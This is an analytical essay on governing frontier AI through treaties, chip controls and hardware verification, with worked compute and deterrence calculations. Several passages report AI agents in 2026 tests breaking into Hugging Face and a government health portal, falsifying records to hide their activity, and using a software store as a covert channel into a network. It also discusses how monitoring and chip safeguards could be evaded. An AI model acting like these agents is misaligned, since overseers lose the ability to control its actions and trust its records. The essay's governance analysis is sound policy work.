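In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in a blog post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI systems. This international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they used their models.

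The three men did not explain what would happen if a government told its companies to ignore the inspectors. The IAEA has to send such cases to the UN Security Council. An AI agency that did the same would depend on the votes of the United States and China, which are home to most of the leading AI companies and can each veto a penalty.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Pope were among those who supported similar ideas that year. But nobody had yet worked out a substantial proposal, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

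### What the United Nations created

Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts, who published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. They recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries use AI, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They did not recommend an agency for the time being, but thought governments might later need one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The drawback of waiting is that such bodies take years to set up. The IAEA opened nearly four years after Eisenhower proposed it.

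In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two of the recommended bodies, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Its yearly summary of research must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups.

Neither the scientific panel nor the Dialogue can enforce anything. The panel's scientists have no right to enter a data centre or see a company's unpublished test results, and the Dialogue cannot bind the governments that attend it. The United States still voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two.

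In September 2025 over 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. They called for robust enforcement but left its design to governments.

### Refusing chips to states that break the rules

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, designed an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. It would build on national rules for models trained with more than about 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used to measure the size of a training run. The agency would begin by checking whether companies followed their published safety policies. Later it would monitor data centres remotely, and eventually it might send auditors.

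A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar states without agency-certified national rules from importing the most advanced AI chips. Belfield argues that this penalty would be easier to organise than nuclear export controls. Controlled dual-use nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A few governments could therefore impose the penalty without asking the Security Council.

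The governments enforcing such an agreement would be unlikely to punish themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. American companies also design most of the leading chips, so the agreement could punish almost any country except the United States.

China might also escape much of the penalty by making its own chips, just as a state with its own uranium loses little when the IAEA cuts off assistance. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best chips the United States would license for sale to them, because China was developing its own. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he adds that China is probably "many years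 behind", which suggests that a ban could still hurt it for some time. But smuggling would weaken a ban. Gomes describes one network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries' AI rules instead of inspecting individual projects. Members could ban imports of goods made with the help of AI in uncertified countries. The bans could hurt even a country that made its own chips, but customs officers would struggle to tell which factories had used AI.

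### A treaty that permits sabotage

Some researchers want to stop the largest AI projects. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. This early draft borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In November 2025, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

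Under the MIRI team's proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. Anyone who owns chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in registered, monitored sites. The team calls its thresholds guesses and suggests that governments might settle such details outside the treaty, as they did with nuclear inspections under the NPT.

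The table compares the limits in several proposals with the size of actual and predicted training runs. The figures for AI models and for 2030 are Belfield's.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10²¹ | OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019 |
| 10²⁴ | The most that the MIRI draft would allow |
| 10²⁵ | A possible first ceiling for the "Compute Pause Button" described below |
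| 2 × 10²⁵ | OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023 |
| 10²⁶ | The level at which extra checks would begin under Belfield's scheme |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | The largest run that might be possible by 2030 |

The MIRI limit is a twentieth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Companies could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe, but they could not train new ones on the scale of GPT-4.

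The draft would also let a member take "protective actions" if it had credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

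Under the MIRI draft, no state could veto enforcement actions, so on paper an accused state could not escape them. But each government would judge the evidence for itself, as League of Nations members did after 1921. League members used that freedom to do too little about Italy. A government acting under the MIRI draft might also overreact, for example by bombing a rival's ordinary data centre on weak evidence.

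A treaty cannot take away the legal rights of states that have not joined it. To justify using force against them, the MIRI team relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. That right depends on an armed attack, and training a model is not one, just as building an atomic bomb was not one in 1946. Even if lawyers accepted the argument, bombing data centres in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so members would probably use force only against weaker countries.

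### Blocking a training run in advance

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying less on punishment. Its "Compute Pause Button" would combine a worldwide register of chips, checks on buyers, export controls, production quotas and limits built into the chips. The paper compares this to employers deducting income tax before they pay wages, which leaves the tax office with fewer debts to collect later. Similarly, a company that could not get a licence or enough chips could not start a forbidden training run. If one did so anyway, regulators could fine the data centre or seize the chips.

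The speed of AI training is a good reason to prefer prevention. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible first ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second as a possible threshold for a computer cluster. A cluster running at that threshold would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours. By comparison, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report the finding to the Security Council until September 2026.

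But somebody would still have to set the limits and keep lowering them, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could meet regularly to revise the limits. Governments would probably argue about each revision, since lowering them could cost a country with large AI companies far more than a country with none.

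The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign led by the Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi, focuses on how governments would negotiate such an authority. It proposes a convention modelled on the one that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, at which delegates could adopt a treaty without unanimous agreement. No single government could then block the text, but any government that lost the vote could still refuse to join, and an authority without the United States or China would leave out most of the largest AI projects.

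| Step | OpenAI leaders' call | AI agency with a chip agreement | MIRI draft | Compute Pause Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | International inspectors and audits | The agency monitors and audits data centres | A technical body tracks chips and inspects sites | Chip register, usage records and audits |
| Deciding on a breach | The authority tests compliance | The agency certifies national rules | Each member can judge the evidence | Regulators apply preset limits |
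| Ordering a penalty | The authority restricts use of the model | Uncertified states lose access to chips | Each member can choose a response | Regulators refuse licences or impose fines |
| Carrying it out | Not specified | Chip-exporting states | Members' own officials and armed forces | Chips with built-in limits, suppliers and regulators |

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

All these proposals borrow from nuclear history, and many experts doubt that this history is a useful guide for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI. Critics object that AI is general-purpose software that changes quickly and comes mostly from private companies. They also note that governments disagree about AI's dangers and that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

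Belfield replies that training is very physical, even if the finished model is not. By 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. An inspector could hardly overlook such a site. But this helps only until training ends. Anyone can copy a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct equivalent. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. An authority would therefore need to act before publication, or control a far larger number of users afterwards.

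Belfield responded in 2024 to the concern that governments did not agree about the dangers of AI. He argued that the main governments already saw advanced AI as a possible threat to national security and that tests of new models would provide more evidence. This may well bring governments closer together, but agreement about the dangers would not be enough. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both knew what an atomic bomb could do, and the Baruch Plan still failed.

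Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, better explain what was missing. They argue that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, while the NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China could similarly share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and smaller states. They might agree on that well before agreeing to limit themselves, though other countries would have reason to complain about unequal treatment, as India did about nuclear inspections.

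Belfield defends the IAEA on the grounds that most assessments consider it very successful at setting standards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance. This reasonably answers the claim that the agency has failed, but all three achievements come before enforcement. Hatz makes a more modest case for the comparison, which is a good reason to study the IAEA but not to copy it. She thinks nuclear history is useful even where AI is different, because it can show which policies would not work.

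### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying records, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

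In September Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company could take the other two alone.

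On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also places no obligations on Chinese companies.

The only negotiations between the two leading AI powers have been much more limited than any of the detailed proposals. Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led a first exchange on AI in September. Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*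 (2026) reports. The two sides set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper article *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one country mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack. But each government would learn only what the other chose to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

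After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports the Chinese account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

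Trump's position on wider rules is unclear. After meeting Xi, he said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the meeting, his government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China protested.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check the promise. They would first have to define a major military action and decide how much a human must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, warned that commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An inspector could not tell from an officer's signature on an order whether the officer had made the decision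 or merely approved the machine's recommendation.

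## How machines could check and enforce AI agreements

Most proposals for AI treaties depend on equipment that nobody has finished building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware tools by how close they were to use and found that the ones a treaty would need most were generally the least ready. The tools that already work, such as cloud companies' billing records, mainly suit a national regulator overseeing companies under its own laws. A treaty between rival governments would need tools that still worked if one government was helping its companies cheat.

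Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide the job of checking into four questions:

1. Did the developer use its chips as it declared?
2. Did that use comply with the rules?
3. Did known data centres do any large undeclared work?
4. Does anyone have a hidden data centre?

A government that wants to cheat will look for whatever inspectors are worst at checking. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, because checking smaller ones would intrude on far more people.

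### Counting chips and locating them

A chip register would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owners and locations from the factory to the scrapyard. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, so inspectors could count new chips at the plants. They could then check random samples of chips against the register. The millions of chips sold before the register began would be harder to trace.

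Governments could also check remotely roughly where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its own secret key and sends back. Light travels 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip is at most 150 km from the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because ordinary networks also cause delays. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The method locates the secret key, so it works only if the key stays inside the chip. It also doesn't show what the chip is doing.

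### Checking what the chips did

A chip could keep a signed record of its work. The chip would start only with approved basic software, which would take a digital fingerprint of the code, the data and the finished model. Inspectors could compare these fingerprints with the developer's declaration, and any later change to the files would show up as a mismatch. Some AI chips already sign statements about their own software. But according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's protected mode did not yet cover jobs that ran on several chips in 2025, and large training runs use many thousands.

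Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough to provide reliable evidence against their owners. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections of leading companies' chips, and a flaw in the hardware usually lasts as long as the chip does. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors could repeat part of the training on their own chips, so they would not have to trust the developer's. The developer would save snapshots of the model during training, along with the data used between them. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from the earlier snapshot and check whether they reached the later one. Results can differ slightly between machines, so inspectors would have to accept an approximate match, which leaves some room for cheating. Researchers have published several such methods, but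 nobody has proved that a developer could not fake a convincing record.

Re-running declared work can't reveal undeclared work in the same building. To detect that, inspectors could measure electricity use and check whether the declared jobs account for it. Small errors matter in a large data centre. If inspectors could account for only 95 per cent of the work of 100,000 chips, the remaining capacity could perform 10²⁴ operations in about six days. That is the most the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow for a training run.

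Even an accurate record does not show whether a model is dangerous. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no comparable test that experts generally accept.

### An AI inspector in a sealed room

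Some checks need judgement. An inspector might have to read a company's training code to see whether it skipped a required safety test, and the company would not want a foreign official to read it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system might do this work, because its operators could wipe its memory afterwards. Combined with their design for a jointly guarded computer cluster, the procedure might run as follows:

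1. Both sides agree on the AI inspector, the questions it will answer and the form of its answers.
2. The inspecting side supplies the computers and makes sure that nobody alters them.
3. The developer's side guards the room and controls every cable, device and person that leaves it.
4. The developer loads its model, data and code, and the AI inspector examines them, devising new tests as it goes.
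5. Only the verdict leaves the room, and the two sides wipe the machines.

A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit of information, while a leading model can take up trillions of bits. Even a thousand verdicts could not leak the model, but a well-chosen question might still reveal a valuable fact about it.

Part of this system exists. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, using protected modes in existing chips. The AI inspector is still a proposal, and Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI systems would be reliable enough. AI systems have since become much more capable, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to falsify records, so capability alone would not make an AI system a trustworthy inspector.

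Secrecy would also weaken the verdict politically. If the system reported a breach, the accused government could claim the inspector had made a mistake, and other governments could not see the evidence to judge for themselves. Answering the claim would require releasing some of the information the sealed room was meant to protect.

### A worked example

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an Nvidia H100's theoretical maximum.

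100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Inspectors who came every three months could miss the whole run unless the chips or the meters kept records. A hidden site a tenth of the size, with 10,000 chips, could still finish the same run in about 290 days.

If 1 per cent of declared sites are breaking the rules and inspectors make 300 random checks, each check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a compliant site. The chance that all 300 do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach.

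This result assumes that inspectors have a complete list of sites, choose from it at random and recognise every breach they find. It also assumes that sites cannot hide evidence before a visit. The table shows what happens if some of these assumptions are wrong.

| Sites in breach | Breaches that inspectors recognise | Chance of finding at least one in 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of declared sites | All | 95% |
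| 1% of declared sites | Half | 78% |
| 0.1% of declared sites | All | 26% |
| Undeclared sites only | All | 0% |

Undeclared sites are the most serious problem, because inspectors can't select a site that is missing from their list. A government needs only one site to carry out a forbidden run, so the assumption that 1 per cent of sites are in breach may be too high.

There are probably few enough sites with 100,000 chips for inspectors to visit them all, so random sampling is more useful for checking a declared training run. If a developer divides the run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 1 per cent of them, re-running 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of catching it. But this repeats 3 per cent of the run, which would take 1,000 similar chips 87 days. Dividing the run into 100,000 segments would reduce that to about nine days, but the developer would have to store ten times as many snapshots,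 each of which can take terabytes.

Inspectors would need other ways to find hidden sites, such as following chips from the factory, looking for heat in satellite images or asking people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and a secret project would also need builders and suppliers. Governments could quickly introduce rewards for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, because neither needs new technology. But a government hiding a project might choose a small, loyal team, which could shrink further as AI systems take over more engineering.

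A party that cheats on an agreement might not need a large site. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small compared with the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up. If it does, inspectors will have many more places to search.

### Chips that need a licence

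The simplest kind of machine enforcement works like a prepaid electricity meter. A signed licence lets a chip perform a set number of operations. The chip counts them and needs a new licence when they run out. In one design Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel sells a product that unlocks extra processor functions in a similar way, but a treaty would need a lock that a government could not easily remove.

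The size of the allowance determines how quickly a regulator could react. In the worked example, each chip performs 10²¹ operations during the run. If a licence covered a tenth of that, the owner would need a new one about every three days, and the regulator could stop a suspicious run early. Such frequent renewals would also expose ordinary businesses to faults at the licensing office.

Licences could also help if a government diverted chips to a secret site and claimed to have lost them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest refusing to license any chips reported lost, which would do no harm if the report were true.

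A single licensing office would have enormous power over other countries' computers, so several governments might share the job. Each would hold a digital key, and a chip would accept a licence only if enough of them had signed it. If a licence needs k of n votes, a government with n − k + 1 votes can block it alone. For example, a government with four of ten votes can block a licence that needs seven. Ansari calls this idea speculative and knows of no prototype. Nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what should happen if a government did not answer.

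### Hardware that refuses forbidden work

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. They would seal an AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that handled everything going in and out. This processor could add up the operations of many linked chips, sign reports about their work and refuse jobs that broke a rule. For example, it might stop a training run that passed a certain size without a required safety test. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could disable the chip permanently. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers changes to AI chips ranging from new software to built-in hardware.

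Such a chip would combine detection, judgment and punishment in one step, without a court, a council or another country's customs officers. But it could enforce only rules whose compliance it could measure. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is much easier to program than a ban on dangerous AI, because the chip can count operations, but the danger often depends on what people later do with the result.

Governments would also have to trust the device. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be public so that anyone can examine it. If that were not enough, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the same device. The device would lock if the processors' results differed. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, but presumably either could stop the machine by making its own processor give a different result.

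No enclosure is likely to resist a determined government forever. Ansari argues that protection does not need to be perfect, as long as tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find. This standard is realistic because altering thousands of chips one by one would be extremely expensive. But governments would have to decide how to respond to a broken seal, so this part of enforcement would no longer be automatic.

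### How much of this exists

The table is based on Ansari's ratings, except for the AI inspector, where it follows Baker and colleagues.

| Tool | State of development |
|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Usable now |
| Chip register | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Location checks by software | Need engineering but no basic research |
| Signed records of a chip's work | Basic functions on sale, but treaty use needs research |
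| Re-running samples of training | Published methods without proof that they are secure |
| AI inspector in a sealed system | Pilot of confidential tests, with the AI inspector only proposed |
| Expiring licences built into AI chips | Designs that need research |
| Approval by several governments | Speculative, with no prototype |
| Hardware that refuses forbidden work | Designs that nobody has built or tested against physical attack |

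Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop the missing functions, and that enough chips would have them four years later. If companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's survey appeared, the functions would be in wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. But on Ansari's more pessimistic assumptions, chipmaking will have spread to more countries by about 2032, and governments will no longer be able to rely on a few manufacturers.

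These dates are rough. Ansari relied on published research, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. But known funding for the work has been small. Baker and colleagues report that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a private philanthropic fund, granted $4.1 million for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024. Serious government funding could bring the dates forward.

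### Who writes and updates the rule

Automatic enforcement still requires a political decision, but governments have to make it earlier, when they choose the limit, the exceptions and whose signatures the chips will accept. Snapback worked similarly, since the Security Council agreed in 2015 on what would happen if its members later disagreed about Iran.

A rule for AI would also need regular changes. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ to block the same capability. If every government had to sign the change, one that wanted a looser limit could refuse, and the old limit would restrain developers less each year.

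Aarne and Petrie propose that each set of rules expire, perhaps after three months, and that chips lock unless their owners install the next set. But any government that could veto the next set could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the governments, such as a majority, extend the old rules. When governments cannot agree, this would shift the advantage from those willing to let the chips lock to those that prefer the old rules.

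| Rule programmed into the chips | Result of a deadlock | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The old limit stays until all governments sign a new one | The limit weakens as methods improve | Governments that want a looser limit |
| Chips lock unless all governments sign | All the chips stop | A government that can best survive a shutdown |
| A majority can extend the old limit | Chips keep working under the old limit | The majority |
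| One government's signature is enough to extend it | Chips keep working under the old limit | Any government that prefers the old limit |

Three months is also a long time in AI development. If governments tightened the limit, an owner of 100,000 chips who kept the old rules until they expired could complete three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before then.

Governments might try to make the updates automatic too. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a new model matches an earlier one's test scores with less computation. Governments would then have less to negotiate each time, but they would still have to agree on the tests and the size of the safety margin. The European Commission can already revise the EU's computing threshold without a full vote in the European Parliament, but the United States and China have no shared institution that either would likely trust with that power.

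A government might also secretly learn to bypass the controls on its own chips. It could then break the rules while refusing to sign any change that would release its rivals from them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported what they do, rather than refusing forbidden work. If the reports revealed a breach, the other side could stop complying at once, without having to unlock its own chips first. Governments would then have to choose the penalty themselves, as they do after a nuclear inspection.

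## Whether machine enforcement removes states' reasons to refuse

Machines could strengthen an agreement by catching more violations or by making penalties more certain, but a machine that does one may not do the other. Suppose, as before, that a government that cheats gains 10 if it goes unpunished and loses 30 if others punish it. It gains on average from cheating when the chance of punishment is below 25 per cent. The table shows the chance of punishment with better and worse inspectors.

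| Chance of detection | If a penalty follows one detected breach in five | If a penalty follows nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 45% |
| 90% | 18% | 81% |

Inspection cannot deter cheating without penalties, however good the inspectors are, but even mediocre inspectors are enough if the cheating they detect is nearly always punished. Most of the proposed devices, including chip registers, signed records and sealed AI inspectors, improve only detection. Better evidence might shame some governments into acting, but a state with a veto could still block penalties.

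Detection does not always lead to action, even inside one company. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on its research network. They traced it to AI agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using a software store as a message board and a route into the network. OpenAI could have stopped the test without asking any other company or government, but according to its technical report, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in another run of the same test broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several such signs.

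### What a sealed inspector would still reveal

States fear that inspectors will spy on them, because human inspectors remember what they see and their governments may ask them about it. A sealed AI inspector would reduce this fear because it would disclose only its verdict.

This would protect a country's models and code better than it would protect its buildings. A chip register and location checks would show other governments roughly where a country kept its computers. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate AI. If governments adopted that policy, they could use the register to choose targets. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, but the register might also expose smaller military sites.

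Both sides would also have to trust the inspector's code and hardware. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz summarises, studied American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety. He found that complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A sealed AI inspector would be very complex, so governments might need a good deal of trust in each other to build a machine meant to replace that trust.

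Toby Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, argues that key ideas would leak even from an AI project as secure as the wartime Los Alamos laboratory. If he is right, governments would lose fewer secrets to inspectors than they fear, since spies would obtain many of them anyway. But a government would have to admit inspectors, whereas it can try to catch spies.

### Who would choose what the machine counts

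In 1947 the Soviet Union expected to lose most votes in the Security Council. A fixed rule built into chips would have suited it better than enforcement by vote in one respect, because a hostile majority could not have chosen to punish the Soviet Union and excuse an American ally for the same act. A chip would count a Chinese company's operations the same way as an American company's.

Governments could still choose a rule that suited them. If developers in one country need 10²⁶ operations to train a certain model, developers in another country with better methods might need only a quarter as many. A limit of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would then stop the first country's model and allow the second's. The limit would apply to both countries, but their governments would know in advance which one it would hurt.

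The limit would also need regular changes, and whoever made them would have some of the discretion that the machine was supposed to remove. Governments could restrict that discretion by writing a narrow range for each update into the treaty, but a sudden technical advance might then make the whole range useless.

### Penalties that nobody has to vote for

Governments often refuse to punish a violator because doing so would also hurt their own countries. A chip that blocks a forbidden training run avoids most of that harm, since nobody has to send soldiers and other countries' companies can continue most of their trade. This is the strongest argument for automatic penalties, because better inspection does not reduce the harm governments face when they act on what inspectors find.

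Machine enforcement might also help when two governments each want the other to disarm first, as in the Baruch talks. Two AI powers could program their chips to apply a limit at the same moment. But they would first have to register the chips, and a government that had hidden some of its own would gain from the limit on the other's chips.

The penalty would affect only the chips under the treaty's control. It could not make an army withdraw or recover stolen uranium, so it would be little help in enforcing most international rules. A country with its own chip industry could also make chips without the locks. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If 30,000 of them were equally powerful domestic chips without locks, and the treaty locked the other 70,000, the country could still finish the run in about 96 days, a delay of little more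 than two months.

Governments might also refuse to let a severe penalty take full effect. Locking most of a country's advanced chips could disrupt its hospitals and banks, so negotiators would want an emergency override. The accused government's allies would then press whoever controlled the override to use it. In 1965, UN members gave up an automatic penalty because they did not want to find out whether the Soviet Union would carry out its threat to leave. An override would make it easier for governments to back down in the same way.

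### The price of restraint

The more power a government expects from AI, the more it may want in return for slowing down. Suppose two rivals are racing for an advantage worth X to the winner, and the loser suffers a loss of the same size. If a government thinks its chance of winning is w, the race is worth this much to it:

wX − (1 − w)X = (2w − 1)X

A government that thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning values the race at 20 if the prize is 100, and at 200 if the prize is 1,000. It will want at least that much to stop. If its rival agrees about the odds, the rival would gain the same amount from a truce and could in theory pay for one. But if both governments think they have a 60 per cent chance, each will expect the other to pay.

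An equal limit on both sides would not settle this argument, because the leading country would lose its chance to win and the other might stay behind for as long as the limit lasted. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, warn that a rival is unlikely to consider a plan fair if it preserves one country's technological lead.

Penalties also deter less when the gain from cheating is larger. If the gain rises from 10 to 270 and the penalty stays at 30, the chance of punishment must exceed 90 per cent to make cheating unprofitable. A government that had already gained decisive power could probably ignore the penalty, and only a device that stopped the work in advance would help against it.

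The danger of the race is the best reason to expect more restraint. Suppose the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that costs each side 2,000. If no disaster occurs, the leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize of 1,000, and the race is worth 200 to it. The risk of disaster lowers that value to 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 2,000, or −20. Even the leader would then do better to stop, if it could rely on its rival to stop too.

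Evidence of shared danger might therefore help an agreement more than a better inspector would. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot" for the world. One of the outside investigators suggested on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning. Boudreaux and colleagues still think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI means.

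If both sides in the simple race were equally likely to win, neither would need compensation to accept a truce. But Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, find that closely matched competitors can be particularly dangerous. They add that investment in safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

### Industry, freedom to cheat and voters

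Machine enforcement might restrict industry less than nuclear controls do. A high limit on training would not affect most companies, whereas nuclear safeguards cover ordinary power stations. This advantage would shrink as governments had to lower the limit in response to better methods.

Leaders who want to be able to break a rule occasionally would have more reason to refuse a chip that blocks prohibited work than a treaty with modest penalties. The chip's reliability could therefore attract one government but make another unwilling to sign.

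Constitutional objections to machine enforcement might be weaker than those to a UN army, because locking a chip doesn't send anyone to war. But many voters would probably object to foreign officials holding keys to their country's computers, especially if a mistake could shut down ordinary businesses.

### Agreements that could last for millions of years

States have usually been able to escape a bad treaty, because members stop enforcing it or new governments abandon it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research organisation Forethought dates to October 2022, that AI could change this. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the intellectual work that people do. They claim that an institution run by such systems could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument depends on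 four conditions:

1. The institution can store its goals digitally and repair any errors by comparing copies.
2. It can preserve AI systems that understand those goals and consult them about cases nobody foresaw.
3. Its AI staff do not age or die, and it can check them against the originals to prevent their aims from drifting.
4. No outside power is strong enough to overthrow it.

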